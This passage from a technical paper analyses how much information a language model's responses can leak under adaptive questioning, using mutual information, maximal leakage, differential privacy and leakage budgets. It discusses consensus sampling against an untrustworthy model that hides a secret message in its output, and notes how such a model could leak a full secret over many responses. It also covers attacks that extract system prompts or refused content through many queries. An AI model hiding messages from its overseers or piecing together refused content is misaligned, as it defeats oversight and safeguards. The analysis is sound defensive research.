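A limit b on each response can therefore be added up over adaptive queries only if L(q,p) ≤ b for every query q and every distribution p that earlier responses could have produced. Listing those distributions is rarely practical, so the usual approach is to take the maximum leakage over all priors. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, calls this maximum the capacity, though for a different leakage measure. For mutual information, a bit query has a capacity of 1 bit and a code query has a capacity of 100 bits. Ten bit queries and one code query can therefore reveal at most 110 bits, which is exactly what the adaptive observer learns.

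Even when the hidden variable X is a single bit, the worst-case leak per response can be much larger than the leak from the first response. In the 60/40 coin example, suppose X is 1 with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5. The first response then leaks only 0.0012 bits, because there is little left to learn. If the observer sees eleven more 0s than 1s, the odds become close to even and the next response leaks 0.029 bits, about 25 times as much. An operator who wants a limit that holds under adaptive questioning therefore has to multiply the number of queries by 0.029 bits, not 0.0012.

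Statisticians face the same problem when they query one dataset repeatedly. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider a system that reports a dataset's average with added noise. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 independent yes-or-no entries, each a fair coin toss, and the noise has variance 1. The true share of yeses is nearly always close to one half, so the noisy answer leaks less than 0.00002 bits about the dataset. But if earlier answers have shown that all the entries are identical, without showing whether they are yes or no, the same query leaks about 0.16 bits. Feldman and Steinke therefore use a condition that must hold for every distribution of the data, even those where the entries depend on one another. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that limits on another measure, max-information,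 also add up if each one holds whatever the earlier outputs were.

*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) points out that starting with independent entries is not enough, because the answers themselves can make the entries dependent. Kaneko and Baldwin overlook this kind of change in their lower bound for adaptive attackers, where they cap every term of the chain rule at the largest leak under the initial distribution.

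Bounding leakage about the whole internal state makes the sum bound valid again when responses share an unseen cause, but it can't help here because X is already the whole state. Krause and Guestrin's theorem on diminishing returns doesn't help either. It applies to the code and the text, because the responses are independent given X, but only when the list of queries is fixed in advance.

### The same ceiling, reached sooner

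In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) find that adaptive questioning makes a large difference after eleven queries but none with unlimited queries. They consider a system with finite sets of secrets, queries and responses. For each query q, a table gives the probability P(y|x,q) of response y when the secret is x. The system has no memory, so the response depends only on the secret, the current query and fresh randomness.

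A strategy is a rule that takes the responses so far and either gives the next query or stops. It is non-adaptive if the next query depends only on the number of responses so far, which makes the strategy a fixed list of queries. Leakage is the average drop in the observer's uncertainty, which can be measured by any continuous, concave function. Concavity ensures that responses never increase uncertainty on average. With Shannon entropy, the leakage is mutual information. The rules need not involve chance because, as Mestel notes, an observer who wants to choose queries at random could toss all the coins beforehand and then follow a fixed rule.

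An observer can learn at most which class of indistinguishable secrets X belongs to, whether or not their strategy is adaptive. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that an observer reaches this limit by cycling through all the queries forever in a fixed order.

A fixed list needs only a bounded number of queries to leak at least as much as an adaptive strategy. Suppose the strategy sends at most l queries, and k is the number of different queries it might use across all possible responses. A fixed list that sends each of the k queries l times leaks at least as much, because the observer can collect all kl responses first and then run the strategy on them. Whenever the strategy calls for a query, the observer looks up the next unused response to it, and a memoryless system would have responded with the same probabilities. If the secret and the query fully determine every response, one copy of each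 query is enough and the list has length k.

For the code and the text, the adaptive strategy could use any of ten bit queries and 1,024 code queries, so k is 1,034. With l = 11, the theorem guarantees that 11,374 fixed queries are enough. In this case 1,034 are enough, because asking every query once reveals A and also gets the response to the code query that names A. That is still 94 times as many queries as the adaptive observer needs.

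Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate the gap between adaptive and fixed choices with N numbered envelopes. One envelope, chosen at random, contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains a note giving that envelope's number. An adaptive observer can open any envelope, follow the note if there is one, and find the bit in at most two openings. An observer who chooses the envelopes in advance finds the bit only if it is in one of them. If there are 1,000 envelopes and the bit is a fair coin toss, two fixed choices reveal 0.002 bits about it on average, while two adaptive choices reveal the whole bit. Boreale and Pampaloni give N − 1 as the length of the brute-force list, but an observer must list all N envelopes to be certain of reading the bit, because the first N − 1 might all contain notes, which reveal where the bit is but not its value.

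An adaptive strategy can reveal less than a single well-chosen query. In another of their examples, an attacker has a table of ten hospital records and wants to know which belongs to a particular patient. The attacker can ask for the patient's postcode, age or discharge date. An adaptive strategy, which they say is not optimal, asks for the postcode first and then for either age or discharge date, depending on the answer. It yields 2.45 bits, compared with 2.92 for a fixed list of all three queries. In this table, postcode and age together already give 2.92 bits, and age alone gives 2.52, more than the two adaptive queries.

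Boreale and Pampaloni conclude that testing fixed lists of queries may be enough for a system that accepts only a few queries. A language model accepts an enormous number of different prompts, so k can be just as large, and a common ceiling offers little protection in practice. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attacks that revised their prompts after each reply needed far fewer queries than attacks with fixed paraphrases.

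The ceilings can also differ if the system has memory. Suppose the system with the code and the text permanently stops answering after one wrong code. An adaptive observer still learns all 110 bits because it never sends a wrong code. A fixed list of queries, however long, reveals at most about 10.1 bits because its first code query is almost certain to be wrong. A lockout therefore protects well against guessing but doesn't stop an observer who can work out the code from other answers.

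### Finding the informative query

An adaptive observer still has to work out which query to send, which can be very hard. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that it can be hard even to tell whether any query leaks at all. Suppose the secret is one bit x, a query is a string z of zeros and ones, and the system returns x AND φ(z), where φ is a logical formula. A query that makes φ true returns x, and every other query returns 0. Finding out whether any query leaks x therefore means deciding whether φ can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every formula. An operator who tries many prompts and finds no leak faces a similar difficulty, because one untested prompt might disclose everything.

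When the system is small enough to list in full, the observer can compute the best strategy by working backwards. Let V_l(p) be the most that l queries can reveal to an observer with beliefs p, with V_0 = 0. Then

V_l(p) = max over q of { L(q,p) + average over y of V_(l−1)(p after y) }

The expression in braces adds what the query leaks immediately to what the observer can learn later, given the response. At each step, the number of belief states to consider can grow by a factor equal to the number of queries times the number of responses, so exact planning is feasible only for small systems or short strategies.

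A simpler observer could always send the query with the largest immediate leak, but this works badly for the code and the text. The observer first asks for four bits of A. That leaves 64 codes, so a code query now leaks 1.56 bits, more than another bit query would, and the observer guesses codes from then on. After eleven queries the total leak is 4 + 7 × 1.56, or about 14.9 bits, compared with the 110 available. There is an 11% chance that B is among the seven strings the observer has received, but the observer can't tell which one it is.

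Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that choosing each query for its immediate information gain can take roughly n/log n times as many queries as the best strategy, where n measures the size of the problem. This happens because some queries are much more useful together than separately. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes such a case as a treasure hunt, in which one set of tests locates the target quickly, but only for someone who has already run another specific test.

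Golovin and colleagues offer a better rule for an observer who wants to know which group the true hypothesis belongs to. The observer draws a line between every two hypotheses in different groups and weights it by the product of their probabilities. Ruling out either hypothesis removes the line, and the observer picks the query expected to remove the most weight. The expected number of queries is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the best possible, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. If p is one in 10,000, the factor is about 19. An observer can therefore do reasonably well without planning the whole exchange, but has to know how the system would respond under each hypothesis.

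### When adaptivity gains little

Adaptive questioning helps most when how much a query leaks depends strongly on what the observer already knows. If the text B were one bit long instead of 100, a code query could never leak more than 1 bit. Eleven adaptive queries would then reveal 11 bits, compared with 10.001 bits for eleven fixed queries.

In a game of twenty questions, a player can find a number between 0 and 1,023 by adaptively halving the remaining range with each question, or by asking for the number's ten binary digits in a fixed order. Both methods take ten questions, and each answer gives exactly 1 bit of information.

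Noise doesn't change this. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (Chung, Sadler and colleagues, 2016) studies a player who tries to locate a number between 0 and 1 from yes-or-no answers, each wrong with the same probability. If that probability is 10%, an answer reveals at most 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits. A player who always splits the current probability in half gets 0.53 bits from every answer. So does a player who asks once for each binary digit in turn, because the earlier answers give no information about the next digit. After 20 questions, both have 10.6 bits.

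No strategy can do better, because each noisy answer provides at most 0.53 bits, however likely the true answer is to be yes given everything the player has seen. *Noisy group testing via spatial coupling* (2024) uses the same reasoning for laboratories that test pooled samples and may choose each pool after seeing earlier results.

The two players have the same amount of information, but their estimates are not equally good. The one who asks for each digit once has a 10% chance of getting the first digit wrong, and no later answer can correct it. The one who halves the probability keeps returning to doubtful regions, and a slightly modified version of this strategy has an error that provably shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. A fixed list that repeats the questions about the most important digits has an error that shrinks exponentially only in the square root of the number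 of questions, but Chung and colleagues construct fixed lists whose error shrinks exponentially in the number itself.

Adaptivity helps by a modest factor in some cases between these games and the envelopes. *Depth or Description?* (2026) constructs one with two blocks of random bits and a switch that selects a block. The target is the XOR of the bits in the selected block. With two bits per block and no noise, an adaptive observer reads the switch and then the selected block, and learns the target in three queries. The best fixed list of three queries reads the switch and one block. That block is the selected one half the time, so the list reveals 0.5 bits on average instead of 1.

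Golovin and colleagues use a condition called adaptive submodularity, under which the expected gain from a query can only fall as answers arrive, whatever those answers are. When leakage meets this condition, the largest leak measured at the start is a safe limit on every later one, but leakage often fails to meet it. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives the example of a target that is the sum of two measurements and some noise, where seeing one measurement makes the other more informative. The running example also fails the condition, since a response that cancels the one before it raises the next leak back to its starting value. With even starting odds, however, no history raises the leak above that value, so the total leak is still at most the single-response limit times the number of responses.

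An operator can guarantee a limit on the leakage per query by restricting the output. If a service answers only yes or no, each answer reveals at most 1 bit, whatever the observer already believes, so a hundred adaptive queries reveal at most 100 bits.

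## Leakage limits that remain valid over many responses

Adding up single-response limits over adaptive queries is safe only if each limit holds for every belief the observer might have reached. Two strict measures, maximal leakage and differential privacy, give limits that meet this condition, while limits on mutual information, which is less strict, usually don't.

### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define leakage by how much a response helps someone guess. Let U be anything that depends on X, such as the four-digit number itself or its first digit. The maximal leakage is the smallest ℓ for which a response multiplies the chance of guessing U by at most 2^ℓ, whatever U is. This worst case over every possible U has a simple formula:

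L(X→Y) = log2 Σ max P(y|x)

The maximum is over the possible values of X, and the sum is over all responses y. If X has no effect on the response, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero.

In the running example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the maximal leakage is log2 1.2, or 0.263 bits. The observer's chance of guessing X rises by the same factor of 1.2, from 50% to 60%. The maximal leakage is nine times the mutual information of 0.029 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can exceed it by any factor. For the 20-bit password that each reply has a 0.001 chance of stating, one reply leaks only 0.02 bits on average, but it raises the chance of guessing the password from one in a million to one in a thousand, so its maximal leakage is 10.0 bits.

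The formula depends on which values of X are possible, but not on how probable they are. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, use this fact to prove an adaptive composition lemma. Suppose the maximal leakage of response i is at most ki, whatever the earlier responses were. Then the total is at most k1 + … + kn, even if the observer bases each query on those responses. The proof starts from an inequality that resembles the chain rule:

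L(X→Y1,Y2) ≤ L(X→Y1) + L(X→Y2|Y1)

The last term is the maximal leakage of the second response after whichever first response makes it largest. An earlier response can change the odds of the hidden variable's values and rule some out, but it can't make an impossible value possible. The formula takes its maximum over the values that are still possible, so ruling some out can't raise a given query's leakage. A limit calculated before the first query therefore remains valid at every later step.

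In the example of the code and the text, a code query has a maximal leakage of 100 bits from the beginning, because for each of the 2^100 strings, some possible X makes the system return that string with certainty. The maximal leakages of the eleven queries therefore add up to 110 bits, which is the amount the adaptive observer learns.

The lemma requires each response to use fresh randomness once X, the query and the earlier responses are known. In the two-bit example, the fixed bit Z breaks this condition. The operator therefore has to apply the limit to the whole state S, and each response leaks 1 bit about S.

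Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, offer a variant for a known secret that is a function of the whole state. It considers every possible prior over the state but counts only guesses about the secret. In the two-bit example, it gives log2 1.5, or 0.585 bits per response, and these limits also add. (Wang and colleagues write that ordinary maximal leakage composes only when outputs are conditionally independent given the data, but the lemma of Esposito and colleagues also covers outputs that depend on earlier ones.)

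### Differential privacy for the hidden variable

Differential privacy began as a standard for databases. It limits how much one person's entry can change the probability of any published result. The same condition can protect a hidden variable. A response is ε-differentially private if, for every response y and every two possible values x and x′,

P(y|x) ≤ e^ε P(y|x′)

With ε = 0.1, any response is at most 10.5% more likely under one value of the hidden variable than under another. This limit doesn't depend on the observer's beliefs, so it still holds after earlier responses have changed them.

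The condition also limits mutual information. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves that the relative entropy between any two such response distributions is at most ε²/2 nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Mutual information is the average relative entropy from P(y|x) to the observer's overall prediction of the response. That prediction is a weighted average of the distributions for different values of X, and averaging can't raise the relative entropy above the largest value for any pair. Therefore

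I(X;Y) ≤ ε²/2 nats

for every prior. Each increment in the chain rule is the mutual information under some belief the observer has reached, so it obeys the same limit. The total for n adaptive responses is at most nε²/2 nats. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives the matching addition rule for concentrated differential privacy, the related standard behind the ε²/2 limit.

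With ε = 0.1, each response leaks at most 0.0072 bits, and 1,000 responses leak at most 7.2 bits. An observer would still have, on average, at least 6.1 of the original 13.3 bits of uncertainty about the random four-digit number. After 1,843 responses, the limit exceeds 13.3 bits, so it no longer rules out a complete leak of the number.

Because the limit depends on the square of ε, halving ε allows four times as many responses. Esposito and colleagues show that maximal leakage is at most ε nats per response for a single hidden variable, so halving ε only doubles the number of responses this limit allows. Over the same 1,000 responses, the limit adds up to 144 bits.

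Differential privacy is a strict requirement for a language model. A reply that states a given value of the 20-bit password has probability 0.001 when that value is correct and zero otherwise, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality. Greedy decoding also fails if changing X ever changes the reply. An operator would have to prove the inequality for every possible reply to every query the observer can send.

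The inequality must also hold with the rest of the state fixed. In the two-bit example, averaging over Z gives the same response distribution for both values of X, which seems to allow ε = 0. But with Z fixed, changing X makes some responses impossible, so no finite ε works. X must also be independent of the rest of the state. Otherwise, a prompt that states the number twice could pass the test for one copy while the model prints the other.

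### Basic and advanced composition

Composition theorems for differential privacy limit how far the responses together can shift the odds between two values of X. Under basic composition, the values of ε add, so n responses have a combined limit of nε. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves this for independent responses by multiplying their probability ratios, each at most e^ε, which gives a product of at most e^(nε). *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) gives the same rule for adaptive sequences.

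Steinke also shows that no tighter limit covers every possible outcome. In the running example, each 1 shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a thousand 1s in a row would shift them by a factor of 1.5^1000. But that outcome has a probability of only 0.6^1000 even when X is 1.

Advanced composition sets aside outcomes with a small total probability δ. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the combined limit as

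ε′ = ε √(2n ln(1/δ)) + nε(e^ε − 1)

The first term accounts for chance fluctuations in the evidence, and the second for its steady drift toward the true value. When ε is small, the first term dominates for many responses, and the limit grows roughly as √n. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a choice between linear growth and square-root growth with a larger δ.

The table uses ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million.

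| Responses | Basic composition | Advanced composition | Limit on mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 157.7 | 72 |

Basic composition gives a better limit than advanced composition for ten responses, but a worse one for a hundred or more. Beyond about 2,500 responses, the drift is the larger term in the advanced limit, which then grows almost linearly.

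A combined limit of 27.1 still lets the odds between two values change by a factor of about 600 billion, so it gives a four-digit number no useful protection. The limit on mutual information, however, guarantees that 6.1 bits of uncertainty remain on average. Mutual information averages over everything the observer might see, while advanced composition covers nearly every individual outcome, including very unlucky ones.

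### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider an untrustworthy model that tries to smuggle out a secret message in ordinary-looking output. Their method uses k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. It works as follows:

1. A model chosen at random writes a candidate reply.
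2. The software calculates how probable the candidate is under each of the k models.
3. It publishes the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the candidate, it starts again. After R rejections it gives no reply.

A reply that only one model would write is very improbable under the others, so the software almost always rejects it.

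Let X be the message that the untrustworthy models try to leak. One response reveals at most log2(R+1) bits about X. Kalai and colleagues prove this by describing another procedure with the same output distribution, in which the safe models write R candidates and the untrustworthy models influence only which candidate, if any, the software publishes. That choice has R + 1 options, which gives the bound.

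Over n responses there are n such choices, so the total leakage is at most n log2(R+1) bits. The argument doesn't depend on the observer's beliefs, so it also covers adaptive queries. With R = 1 the limit is 1 bit per response, and with R = 4 it is 2.32 bits.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images made by the open model Janus-Pro-7B. One of three image sources hid a random 67-bit number in its images, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. The software published none of these images for any of 30 prompts, with R set from 1 to 4. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts at R = 1 but returned one for every prompt at R = 4.

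With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The source was also not set up to imitate the safe ones. A source that did imitate them could leak the small amount allowed in each response and, without exceeding the limit, disclose all 67 bits over 67 responses at R = 1, or over 29 at R = 4. Kalai and colleagues warn that leakage can accumulate over repeated calls.

The limit on total leakage holds only if at least s models are safe at every response and the safe models' replies are independent of X, given the query and the earlier responses. The second condition fails if X is the number 4071 in a system prompt that every model reads. In such cases, Kalai and colleagues limit only how much more the published response leaks than a response from the safe models would. If the safe models leak the number through their sample invoices, the method may leak it too.

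The method gives no reply when the models don't agree enough. Suppose two of three models are safe and their output distributions overlap by 0.2, on a scale where identical distributions overlap by 1. The chance of no reply is then at most 0.9^R, which is 66% for R = 4. Raising R to 20 lowers this limit to 12% but allows up to 4.4 bits of leakage per response. Overlap can be far smaller for long texts, even between well-behaved models.

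### Limiting harmful information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, study an observer who asks a model a series of permitted questions and uses the replies to infer the answer to a question the model refuses. Here X is that answer, and the provider wants to limit how much an observer can learn about it from k queries. Their measure of this leakage resembles mutual information but counts only the terms for harmful answers.

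A provider may be able to guarantee only that each reply leaks at most b bits. Glukhov and colleagues state that k replies to queries fixed in advance then leak at most kb bits plus a correction for the dependence between replies. For ordinary mutual information, the correction comes from this inequality:

I(X;Y2|Y1) ≤ I(X;Y2) + I(Y1;Y2|X)

The last term is zero if the responses are conditionally independent given X. In the two-bit example it is 1 bit, so the limit for two responses is 1 bit, while the true leak is 0.5 bits. The correction makes the sum a valid upper limit again, but the provider has to measure how strongly the responses depend on one another.

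The theorem can fail when only harmful answers count. Suppose X has one harmful value with probability 0.001 and two equally likely harmless ones. One query returns "yes" for the harmful value and the first harmless value, and another returns "yes" for the harmful value and the second harmless value. A single "yes" raises the probability of the harmful value only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so each reply leaks about 0.001 bits by this measure. Two "yes" replies identify the harmful value, and together the replies leak 0.01 bits, five times the sum of their separate leaks. The correction is zero because X determines both replies. The proof relies on a sum that can't be negative over all values of X but can be over the harmful ones alone. A provider can avoid the problem by counting every answer, as ordinary mutual information does.

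The theorem also doesn't cover adaptive observers. For them, the limit b would have to hold for every belief that earlier replies could produce.

A provider can enforce the limit by withholding replies at random. It sends the model's reply with probability t and otherwise sends an uninformative one, such as an empty message. If the most revealing reply leaks 2 bits and the provider wants to leak at most 1 bit over 100 queries, the per-query limit b is 0.01 bits and t is 0.5%. Glukhov and colleagues show that usefulness falls in the same proportion, assuming the uninformative replies are worthless to the user. Someone who sends all 100 queries then receives half a real reply on average. Planning for 1,000 queries would cut t to 0.05%, and the average over all 1,000 would still be half a real reply.

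The provider could apply the method only to some requests, but another of their theorems implies that any method of meeting the limit restricts what ordinary users can learn wherever the information they want overlaps with the harmful information.

### Why the sums are loose

A sum of worst-case limits grows linearly with the number of responses, while the true total levels off as responses repeat what the observer already knows. In the running example, the largest probability ratio is 1.5, so ε is 0.405 and mutual information is at most 0.119 bits per response. After nine responses, the sum of these limits exceeds the one bit the hidden variable contains, although ten responses reveal only 0.25 bits.

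For maximal leakage, the sum passes one bit after four responses. An observer who has seen those four responses guesses X correctly 64.8% of the time, so the true maximal leakage is 0.37 bits. The sum for the 20-bit password becomes uninformative even sooner. After two replies it is 20.1 bits, more than the whole password, but the true maximal leakage is 11.0 bits because the second reply only doubles the chance of a disclosure.

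An operator who knows how the responses overlap can calculate a tighter limit on the total leakage. Without that knowledge, the operator has to use the sum, because in some systems, such as the one with the code and the text, the total leakage reaches that limit.

### Enforcing a total budget

To turn such a sum into a guarantee, an operator has to set a limit on total leakage, count each response's leakage toward it, and stop before the total exceeds it. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* uses the term "privacy filter" for a rule that stops in time and "privacy odometer" for a running estimate of the loss so far. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that a filter can match the rate of advanced composition even if the privacy level of each response depends on earlier responses. The accounting must also cover the decision to stop, because the stopping time could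 otherwise reveal more about X.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to track leakage when people ask a cloud model about a private document. A small model on the user's device reads the document, while the cloud model sees only the question and the answer so far. For each token, software on the device measures how far the document shifts the probabilities from a public reference based on the cloud model's predictions, and adds the result to a running total. Once the total reaches the limit for that answer, the software stops using the document.

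If each answer has a budget of β nats, it reveals at most β nats about the document, whatever the cloud provider already believes. The limit for n answers is nβ, so the user needs to keep a single running total for the document across all conversations. For example, a random six-digit code in the document has 13.8 nats of uncertainty. At 4 nats per answer, the limit after four answers is 16 nats, which is no longer low enough to rule out the provider knowing the code.

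The charge limits how much an answer could depend on the document, which may be more than the answer actually conveys. In a test with a hidden six-digit code, no answer contained the code, even though each answer had a budget of 16 nats.

A tight budget also makes the system less useful. Yuan and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems and hid the numbers from the cloud model. With no limit on leakage, accuracy was 83%, compared with 41% for the smaller of two device models working alone. The leakage counted against the budget averaged between 52 and 72 nats per answer, depending on the set-up. Budgets of 16 nats or less left accuracy close to that of the cloud model without the numbers, while 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain.

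A budget must apply to the hidden variable rather than to each user account. With ε = 0.1, an operator can allow 138 responses before the limit on mutual information exceeds 1 bit. If every account gets 138 responses, the limit for someone with ten accounts is 9.95 bits. The operator therefore has to link accounts that belong to one observer, but linking fails if separate customers share their responses.

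The safe alternative is to count every response that anyone receives under the same X. For a service that sends a million replies, limiting total leakage to 1 bit requires an ε of about 0.0012, so no reply could be more than 0.12% more likely under one value of X than under another. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that when a model's context contains private examples and every query counts against the privacy budget, unlimited queries exhaust any finite budget.

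When the budget runs out, the operator can refuse further queries, repeat stored answers or replace the secret. A new random number in the system prompt starts with a full budget. A trait in the model's weights has a single budget for all users, and the operator can't renew it without changing the model.

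## From bits to a correct guess: how many responses are needed

A budget in bits limits what an observer learns on average, but an operator usually wants to know how likely the observer is to guess the hidden variable correctly. If all values are distinguishable, total leakage levels off at H(X) as responses accumulate, while the chance of a wrong guess keeps falling exponentially.

### The chance of a wrong guess

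To minimize the chance of error, an observer picks the value x with the largest P(x) × P(y1,…,yn|x). In the running example, both values start out equally likely, so the observer takes a majority vote, guessing 1 if more than half of the responses are 1s. Each response has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the vote fails when more than half of them are wrong. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this.

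| Responses | Total leakage, in bits | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 40% |
| 35 | 0.61 | 11.4% |
| 101 | 0.92 | 2.1% |
| 131 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| 235 | 0.996 | 0.1% |

Between 131 and 235 responses, the observer gains less than 0.04 bits because it already has nearly all the information available, but its chance of error falls about tenfold. In the long run, the chance of error halves roughly every 34 responses. This is the Chernoff rate, which also governs how fast the leakage approaches its maximum.

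An observer who may stop early needs fewer responses on average. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of X = 1 by 1.5 and each 0 divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the lead of one over the other. A lead of eleven gives odds of 86 to 1, slightly too low for an error of 1%, so the observer stops at a lead of twelve, which gives 130 to 1, or an error of 0.8%. The lead grows by an average of 0.2 per response toward the true value, and its average at stopping is about 11.8 because a few runs end on the wrong value. The observer therefore needs about 11.8/0.2 = 59 responses on average, less than half of what a fixed-length vote requires, though some runs end after twelve and others take well over a hundred.

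### What Fano's inequality can show

Robert Fano found a link between the two quantities in the early 1950s. Let e be the chance of a wrong guess and m the number of possible values of X. Then

H(X|Y1,…,Yn) ≤ h(e) + e log2 (m − 1)

To see why, suppose we tell the observer whether the guess was right. This gives at most h(e) bits. If the guess was right, no uncertainty is left. If it was wrong, m − 1 values remain, with at most log2 (m − 1) bits of uncertainty among them. So an observer who is still very uncertain must often be wrong.

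For a one-bit variable, the last term vanishes. After 101 responses in the running example, 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, so Fano's inequality implies an error of at least 1.0%. The true error is 2.1%, about twice that bound.

When all m values are equally likely, a simpler version is often enough:

e ≥ 1 − (I(X;Y1,…,Yn) + 1) / log2 m

With ε = 0.1, differential privacy limited what a thousand responses could leak about a random four-digit number to 7.2 bits. By Fano's inequality, the observer must then guess wrong at least 38% of the time. This guarantee is rather weak, because the inequality alone doesn't rule out a 62% chance of guessing the number in one try, even though more than six bits of uncertainty remain on average.

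The inequality can also give a minimum number of responses. If the observer fixes the queries in advance, n responses that each leak I bits supply at most nI bits in total, so

n ≥ [H(X) − h(e) − e log2 (m − 1)] / I

In the running example, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 32 responses for an error of 1%. For an error of one in a billion the minimum is 35, and it never goes higher, because the responses only have to supply one bit. The majority vote needs 133 responses to get below 1% and 235 to get below 0.1%. Fano's inequality shows that an observer can't do well with very few responses, but it is almost no help in working out how many more are needed for a smaller error.

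### Measuring the guess directly

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that mutual information is the wrong measure if the threat is a single correct guess, because a variable can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. If half of all operators keep a default password and the rest choose a random 20-bit one, the entropy is 11 bits, but someone who always guesses the default is right half the time before seeing any response.

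Smith's alternative starts from the chance of guessing X correctly in one try, which is max P(x) before any response. Min-entropy is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

H∞(X) = −log2 max P(x)

After a response, the chance of a correct guess is Σ P(y) max P(x|y), with the maximum over x. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances:

log2 [chance after the response / chance before it]

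After 35 responses in the running example, the chance of a correct guess is 88.6% and the min-entropy leakage is 0.82 bits, compared with 0.61 bits of mutual information. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) notes that min-entropy leakage is largest when all values are equally likely. In that case it equals maximal leakage.

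Two programs similar to Smith's examples show that a program can leak fewer bits on average and still make the secret much easier to guess. Both hold a random 64-bit secret. One prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints the number 1. The other always prints the last nine bits. The first leaks 8.2 bits on average and the second leaks 9, so by mutual information the first is slightly safer. But someone who sees the first program's output learns the whole secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second's has about a one in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing it.

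The chance of a correct guess before and after a leak can be compared by ratio or by difference, and Boreale and colleagues use both. A response with a 0.001 chance of stating a 20-bit password multiplies the chance of a correct guess by about a thousand but adds only a tenth of a percentage point. One response in the running example multiplies it by just 1.2 but adds ten points. Which leak is worse depends on whether the operator worries about rare disasters or about everyday accuracy.

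### A proposed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, propose a formula that would convert bits directly into queries. They write T for what the attacker wants to know and Z for what the attacker sees after one query. To reach an error of at most ε, they state, any attacker needs at least

N = log2 (1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. They present this as a theorem that covers adaptive attackers and any prior, and they add a second theorem according to which an attacker can match the minimum up to constants.

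They then compared the formula with attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to recover a hidden system prompt, obtain harmful content or restore text the researchers had made the model forget. Adaptive attacks revised each request based on earlier replies, while non-adaptive attacks tried paraphrases of a fixed request. No attack could use more than 2,000 queries.

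The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits (the model's scores for possible tokens), the answer with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. Attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

Nobody can compute I(Z;T) exactly for free text, so Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it. They trained small additions to RoBERTa, an older language model, to score how well a signal and an outcome belong together. They then used three standard methods (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) to convert these scores into lower bounds on mutual information, and took the highest.

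If N is proportional to 1/I, a graph of log N against log I has a slope of −1. Across the seven models, the fitted slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for non-adaptive attacks. The slope for adaptive attacks also stayed near −1 when the researchers changed how randomly the models picked tokens.

### Cases that break the formula

The simplest test is a system that holds a fair bit and returns it without noise. One query leaks 1 bit and is enough to guess correctly every time. But for an error probability of 0.001, the formula gives log2 1000, or about ten queries, and this number grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, point out that one sample is enough at every error level when two distributions have no outcomes in common.

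One might hope that only such an extreme case causes trouble. In the running example, however, the formula also exceeds what real observers need.

| Chance of error | Majority vote | Early stopping, on average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 25 | 115 |
| 1% | 133 | 59 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 235 | 90 | 344 |

For an error of 50% the formula requires 35 queries. An observer can reach that by tossing a coin and sending none.

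The early-stopping figures also raise a problem for the paper's second theorem, which uses the same stopping rule. Kaneko and Baldwin take the number of responses the rule needs as evidence that their minimum is tight, but here the rule needs only slightly more than a quarter of that minimum. The proof equates I(Z;T) with the average relative entropy between the two response distributions, but in the running example the relative entropy is 0.117 bits and the mutual information is 0.029 bits. The relative entropy determines how quickly the odds move, and for weak leaks about a fair bit it is about four times the mutual information.

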